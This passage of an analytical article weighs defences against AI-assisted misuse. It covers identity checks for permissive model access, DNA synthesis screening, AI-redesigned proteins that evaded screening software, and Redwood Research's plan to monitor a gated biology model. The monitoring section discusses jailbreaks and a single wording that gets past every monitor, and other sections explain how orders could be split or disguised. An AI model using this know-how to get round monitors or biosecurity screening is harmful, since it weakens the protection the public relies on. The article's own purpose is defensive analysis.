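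Identity checks, even ones that nobody could fool, would stop mattering once an open-weight model could do the same work as the restricted model, and so would the refusals that these checks relax for verified users.

### Privacy, exclusion and breaches

Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals can't apply for the most permissive tier at either company, even though independent researchers find many serious flaws. OpenAI warns that its support staff can't override a decision or describe the checks behind it, so rejected applicants may not learn why. The company also withdrew access from some individual users because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologized, but made them reapply with no guarantee of approval.

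Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Both companies' ordinary models also still help with everyday security work, such as reviewing code. Without verified access, most defenders would realistically face a refusal or have no access at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that this took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. The government later let Anthropic restore access to another model, Mythos 5, for a vetted group.

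The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. A security professional must hand over a passport or a face scan and let the provider keep records of work that may describe a client's unpatched flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store those records in cloud systems they control, but that doesn't help an independent researcher.

Any company that collects identity documents also becomes a target for thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a break-in at an outside support company may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Victims can't change their faces the way they would change a stolen password, and criminals can use the stolen documents to pass identity checks elsewhere.

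A company could reduce this risk by deleting the documents as soon as it has approved someone. But to make a ban last, it has to keep something that identifies the person when they return. It could keep a scrambled form of the passport number, which is enough to detect a match and much less useful to a thief. The police would then have less information, and a banned user with a second passport could get back in.

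## Does the answer change when a single success could be catastrophic?

Fraud and spam do harm through many small successes, so a defense that stops most of them prevents most of the harm. A banned fraudster who gets back in with a second passport may rob a few more people before the next ban. A defense against biological attacks has to be judged differently, because someone trying to start a pandemic needs to get through only once.

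### What halving the attempts achieves

Suppose a fraud crew spends $12,000 a month on staff, accounts and software, and persuades ten victims a month to pay $2,000 each, for a profit of $8,000. If banks stop half of the payments, the crew's income falls to $10,000, which is less than its costs. The crew then has a good reason to quit, which would also spare the five victims a month whose payments the banks don't stop.

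Now suppose that 50 groups try to build a biological weapon over a decade, and each has a 2 percent chance of success. If n is the number of groups and s is each group's chance, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 50 groups each have an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. Halving the number of groups reduces this to 40 percent, which is still a terrible risk. To bring it down to 1 percent with all 50 groups still trying, defenders would have to cut each group's chance about a hundredfold, to 0.02 percent. The real number of groups is probably much smaller. With only two, halving would reduce the risk from 4 to 2 percent, the same proportional reduction as with fraud. But unlike fraudsters, the remaining group wouldn't quit for lack of profit, because it isn't motivated by money.

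Defenders also can't learn from experience the way banks do. Banks see thousands of frauds a day and can count how many a new check stops. But *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. So nobody can measure a net reduction, and the evidence has to come from tests and models.

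### Why some layers multiply and others don't

We can't expect most single defenses to achieve a hundredfold cut, but two mediocre ones together could. If an AI model's safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers, and DNA companies stop 90 percent of those who get past the model, 1 in 100 gets past both. A third layer of the same quality would leave 1 in 1,000.

Layering defenses works only if the layers fail independently. A refusal and a filter on the same model can fail together, because an attacker who switches to an open-weight model escapes both.

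Differences in attackers' skill can also make layers fail together. Suppose that 90 of 100 attackers are novices and ten are experts, and that each layer lets through 1 percent of novices and 90 percent of experts. The first layer lets through about one novice and nine experts, so it stops about 90 percent of attackers. Most of the attackers who reach the second layer are experts, and about eight of them get through. Multiplying the two layers' average pass rates, about 10 percent each, would predict that only one attacker gets through.

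AI could make this worse. A model that can guide a novice through laboratory work might also help with getting a suspicious order past a DNA company. The two layers would then share a weakness even though different companies run them.

### How a DNA company checks an order

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online from companies that make it and mail it to them. The same service could supply the parts of a dangerous virus, and cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Making the poliovirus genome from scratch cost scientists $300,000 in 2002, and IFP estimates that the materials would cost under $1,000 today.

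IFP's authors work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects. They and their partners compared more than 200 points at which someone could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and concluded that synthetic DNA was the best. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. A DNA order also reveals something about the buyer's purpose, unlike an order for pipettes. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it.

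A careful company checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews close matches. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains that the software also compares the protein the DNA would produce, because different DNA can encode the same protein. The company then checks who the customer is, whether their institution is real, and whether the research they describe makes sense. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence when an unknown customer working from a rented office does not.

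Checking the sequence is cheap, and free software exists for it. Checking the customer used to be the expensive part, but IFP cites a study in which an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the AI-assisted check would add little to an honest laboratory's bill.

### How many companies have to take part

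The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of leading suppliers, has voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, wrote that companies that screen produced nearly all synthetic DNA (NTI, 2023). IFP, however, reports that tests have repeatedly obtained hazardous sequences from companies that screened badly or not at all. In a test done for the strategy itself, a short fragment of the Ebola genome was sent to a shared office with no questions asked. Both accounts could be right if the biggest companies screen and many small ones don't, but an attacker needs only one company that doesn't.

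IFP wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A simplified version of its model shows why it aims so high. Suppose the attacker can't tell which companies screen and picks one at random. Let a be the chance that an order gets through, and q the chance that a blocked order ends the attempt, because the attacker gives up or the police step in. If the attacker otherwise tries again, then

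chance of eventual success = a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × q)

The table assumes that screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders and that q is one half.

| Companies that screen | First order gets through | Attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

The first few companies to screen make little difference, as IFP also found. Even when 80 percent of companies screen, the attacker in this example succeeds almost half the time. IFP expects screening to work better than this because its model includes people who never place an order for fear of getting caught. These results depend on the attacker not knowing which companies screen, so IFP opposes publishing a list of them.

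It supports this with the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. But a hidden transmitter works best against thieves who steal many cars. If 2 percent of cars have one, a thief who steals a single car has a 2 percent chance of taking a car with a transmitter, while a thief who steals 100 has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one. A biological attacker may need only a few orders, so hidden screening has to be far more common than LoJack was to deter as strongly.

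### The AI redesigns that got past the software

Screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, but AI can now change a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Its researchers began testing the idea in 2023 with DNA companies and screening software makers.

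*AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (Science News, 2025) reports that researchers generated roughly 76,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins. Biosecurity software flagged nearly all the originals but missed many of the redesigned versions. The team treated this like a newly discovered software flaw, keeping it confidential while the developers prepared patches, and published in October 2025. The patched software still missed about 3 percent.

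The researchers worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. Later laboratory tests on harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software and still keep the protein working.

An attacker might also order a gene in pieces. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut redesigned sequences into fragments and ran them through four patched programs. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers, several of whom work for companies that make or use such software, expect existing programs to become useless if AI learns to design working proteins that bear little resemblance to natural ones. Programs that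 would instead predict what a sequence does aren't ready for use.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026), which describes the free screening program SecureDNA, similarly argues that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that protein design will gradually weaken it. For now, IFP considers AI evasion less urgent than gaps in coverage, since an attacker doesn't need to disguise an order if another company will fill it without screening.

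### The rules in late 2026

The United States issued its first DNA screening policy with real enforcement on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, a government standards agency, has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the companies, which could vouch for themselves under the 2024 rules. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

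The main gap is that privately funded customers can still buy from uncertified suppliers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to these customers, but neither has passed. MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but worried that people could split an order into short pieces across several companies, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

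Europe is further behind. When IFP published its strategy in June 2026, Britain had named mandatory screening as a priority and the European Union had included it in its planned Biotech Act, but neither had a mandate in force. A British analysis cited by IFP estimated that society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. The estimated benefit must depend on a guess about how likely an engineered pandemic is, so it is much less certain than the costs.

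American rules can influence companies elsewhere. At least one German supplier adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. But the United States has only 25 percent of gene-length suppliers, while the EU has 11 percent and China has 33 percent. Even if all three required screening and every company complied, the requirements would cover 69 percent of these suppliers, so IFP's target also depends on suppliers in other countries.

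### What benchtop machines do to the chokepoint

A benchtop synthesizer prints DNA in the customer's laboratory. Researchers like these machines because they don't have to wait for a delivery, but no outside company sees what they print. The manufacturer can check who buys a machine, though not everyone who later uses it. Few are in use so far, and they can't yet make long sequences as well as DNA suppliers can, but IFP expects them to improve and spread.

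Manufacturers can build screening into the synthesizer. Under the American policy, a new synthesizer bought with federal research money must refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorized. IFP says that cryptography makes this possible even for machines with no internet connection. Built-in screening is a safer default, much like Windows 7 ignoring AutoRun on USB sticks, and it likewise doesn't protect machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old synthesizers but doesn't require it.

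Short fragments are a related problem. Up to five times as many companies make them as make whole genes, and it is harder to tell what a short piece is for. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, report that new methods of joining short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself. Monrad also worked on IFP's strategy, so people who have championed screening changed their emphasis within five months. They still think screening is worth completing, but say they would give it lower priority if it stopped working. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

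### Physical chokepoints or model safeguards?

Rescorla argues that defenses against AI-assisted biological weapons will have to be largely physical, because nobody can make an open-weight model refuse. Specialized biology models are even less protected than chatbots. Only 3 percent of biological design tools had any safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. A DNA company's check works the same way whichever model the customer used.

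The case for model safeguards rests partly on gaps in the physical ones. Gronvall notes that DNA can be altered in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. IFP says that modifying a live pathogen one already has is much easier than building one, and it ranks live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint. A model's refusal could obstruct several of these routes at once, since a novice would need advice on any of them.

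How much that is worth depends on whether a lack of advice is what stops attackers. IFP's authors helped fund a trial in which 153 people with no biology experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory, some with access to AI models and some without. The models, from mid-2025, didn't substantially improve performance on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus. If that result still held, refusals would withhold little of use. But the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and models have improved a lot since. IFP's authors bet that this will probably be the last trial of its kind to find no effect.

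When a single success could be catastrophic, both defenses are worth having. Refusals do little against routine fraud, where delaying a phisher by ten minutes achieves almost nothing. But if refusals stop nine novices in ten from getting help with a pathogen, and an order check independently stops nine in ten of the rest, only one novice in a hundred gets through. Refusing these requests also inconveniences few honest users, because so few of them ask about pathogens. Only the order check would remain once a capable open-weight model appeared, though perhaps in a weaker form if that model could also help disguise orders.

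Monrad and colleagues are now looking for further layers of defense, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and collections of live pathogens. They also want better ways to pass warning signs to the police, since a single company may see only a small part of an attack.

### Catching an attacker who needs a hundred answers

A novice probably needs a lot of help, and a provider can use this to get more protection from an unreliable model. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, bases its plan in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* on this idea. Redwood wrote the plan when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current and assumed that attackers could always find a jailbreak.

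Under the plan, the provider removes sensitive biology from the main model's training data. People who need it use a separate model, which costs perhaps five times as much and requires a passport. Several different monitoring programs check each exchange, and some receive only part of it, which makes it harder to get past them all with one trick. Human experts read the most suspicious exchanges. The provider permanently bans anyone they catch seeking a weapon, or even trying to jailbreak the model, and reports suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

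The monitors don't have to be very good. Suppose an attack takes 100 requests and the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5 percent. The chance of catching the attacker before the end is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Redwood raises the objection that 200 people might try, and one would get lucky. At these rates, the chance that at least one of the 200 escapes is about 70 percent. To address this, Redwood would watch the number of cases. If the FBI had more than three open investigations, the provider would have to shut down the biology model or make the monitoring much stricter.

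The calculation also assumes that each request is an independent chance to catch the attacker. But someone who finds wording that gets past every monitor once can probably use it 100 times. Redwood responds that an attacker can't practice against the real system without risking a ban, and it wants teams of experts to try to beat the system before anyone relies on it.

Readers of the proposal raised the concern that, as models become more capable, a few answers may be enough to do serious harm. Redwood acknowledges that between 1 and 30 requests might be dangerous if a model sometimes gave extraordinarily good answers, but considers this less likely.

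| Requests the attacker needs | Chance of being caught, at 5% per request | Detection rate per request needed for a 99.4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |

When a single answer is enough to enable a catastrophe, the provider again needs a nearly perfect filter. So the plan only delays the need for such a filter, and how long depends on how fast models improve. It also does nothing about open-weight models, as Redwood says.

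### Fixing software before attackers get to it

Redwood treats hacking as a volume crime. Thousands of people already do it for a living, so AI mainly makes their work cheaper. Redwood estimates that a provider could let through up to 100,000 criminal requests and still keep the damage below $100 million, or about $1,000 per request. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could do much more damage than that average. But defenders can remove weaknesses in software, unlike those in the human body.

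Developers can give defenders a strong model before anyone else has it. Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and reported that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser.

Rescorla doubts this will work for most software, because few developers get Mozilla's head start. The rest will be searching for flaws at the same time as attackers with similar tools, and he expects attackers to find and exploit many of them before patches reach users. He points out that developers already receive duplicate reports from researchers whose AI tools found the same flaw.

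Those duplicates can help or hurt defenders, depending on who searches first. Suppose Mozilla has fixed 90 percent of the flaws in a program, and an attacker then finds 20 flaws at random. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If the attacker's model tends to find the same flaws as Mozilla's did, the chance is much lower, because Mozilla is more likely to have fixed all 20. If Mozilla has no head start, the same overlap means the attacker has flaws that Mozilla is still trying to patch.

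Users also have to install patches quickly. If open-weight models are six months behind and developers take two months to find and fix a flaw, users have four months to install the patch. A browser that updates itself will easily manage that, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year won't.

Bobby Holley of Mozilla is more hopeful. He argues that a program has a finite number of defects, so AI will eventually help developers remove them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen in the long run. But developers keep adding new code, so they would also have to introduce flaws more slowly than they remove them.

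The other approach is to remove a whole class of flaws at once. Programs in older languages such as C and C++ can read or write parts of the computer's memory that they shouldn't, and attackers exploit these mistakes to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Rewriting a large program used to take so much work that few organizations attempted it, but AI has made it much easier. Developers used Anthropic's Fable model to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in Rust in less than two weeks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to translate old C code automatically through its TRACTOR program.

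Rewriting programs in Rust would help even against flaws that nobody has found yet, so defenders wouldn't have to find them before attackers do. But Rescorla isn't sure that the new programs will be safer overall. People can't carefully review hundreds of thousands of lines of AI-written code, and Rust doesn't prevent other errors, such as forgetting to check a password. Bun was originally written in Zig, a newer language, and there are fewer examples of moving from C or C++, the languages of most old code. Mathematical proofs that a program does what it should could reduce the need for human review, but nobody has yet shown that this works for large-scale rewrites.

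Rescorla would start with the systems that run hospitals, power and water, and with free software that nearly everyone uses, such as Linux. Many of the people who maintain these have very small budgets, so he thinks governments should help pay for the work.
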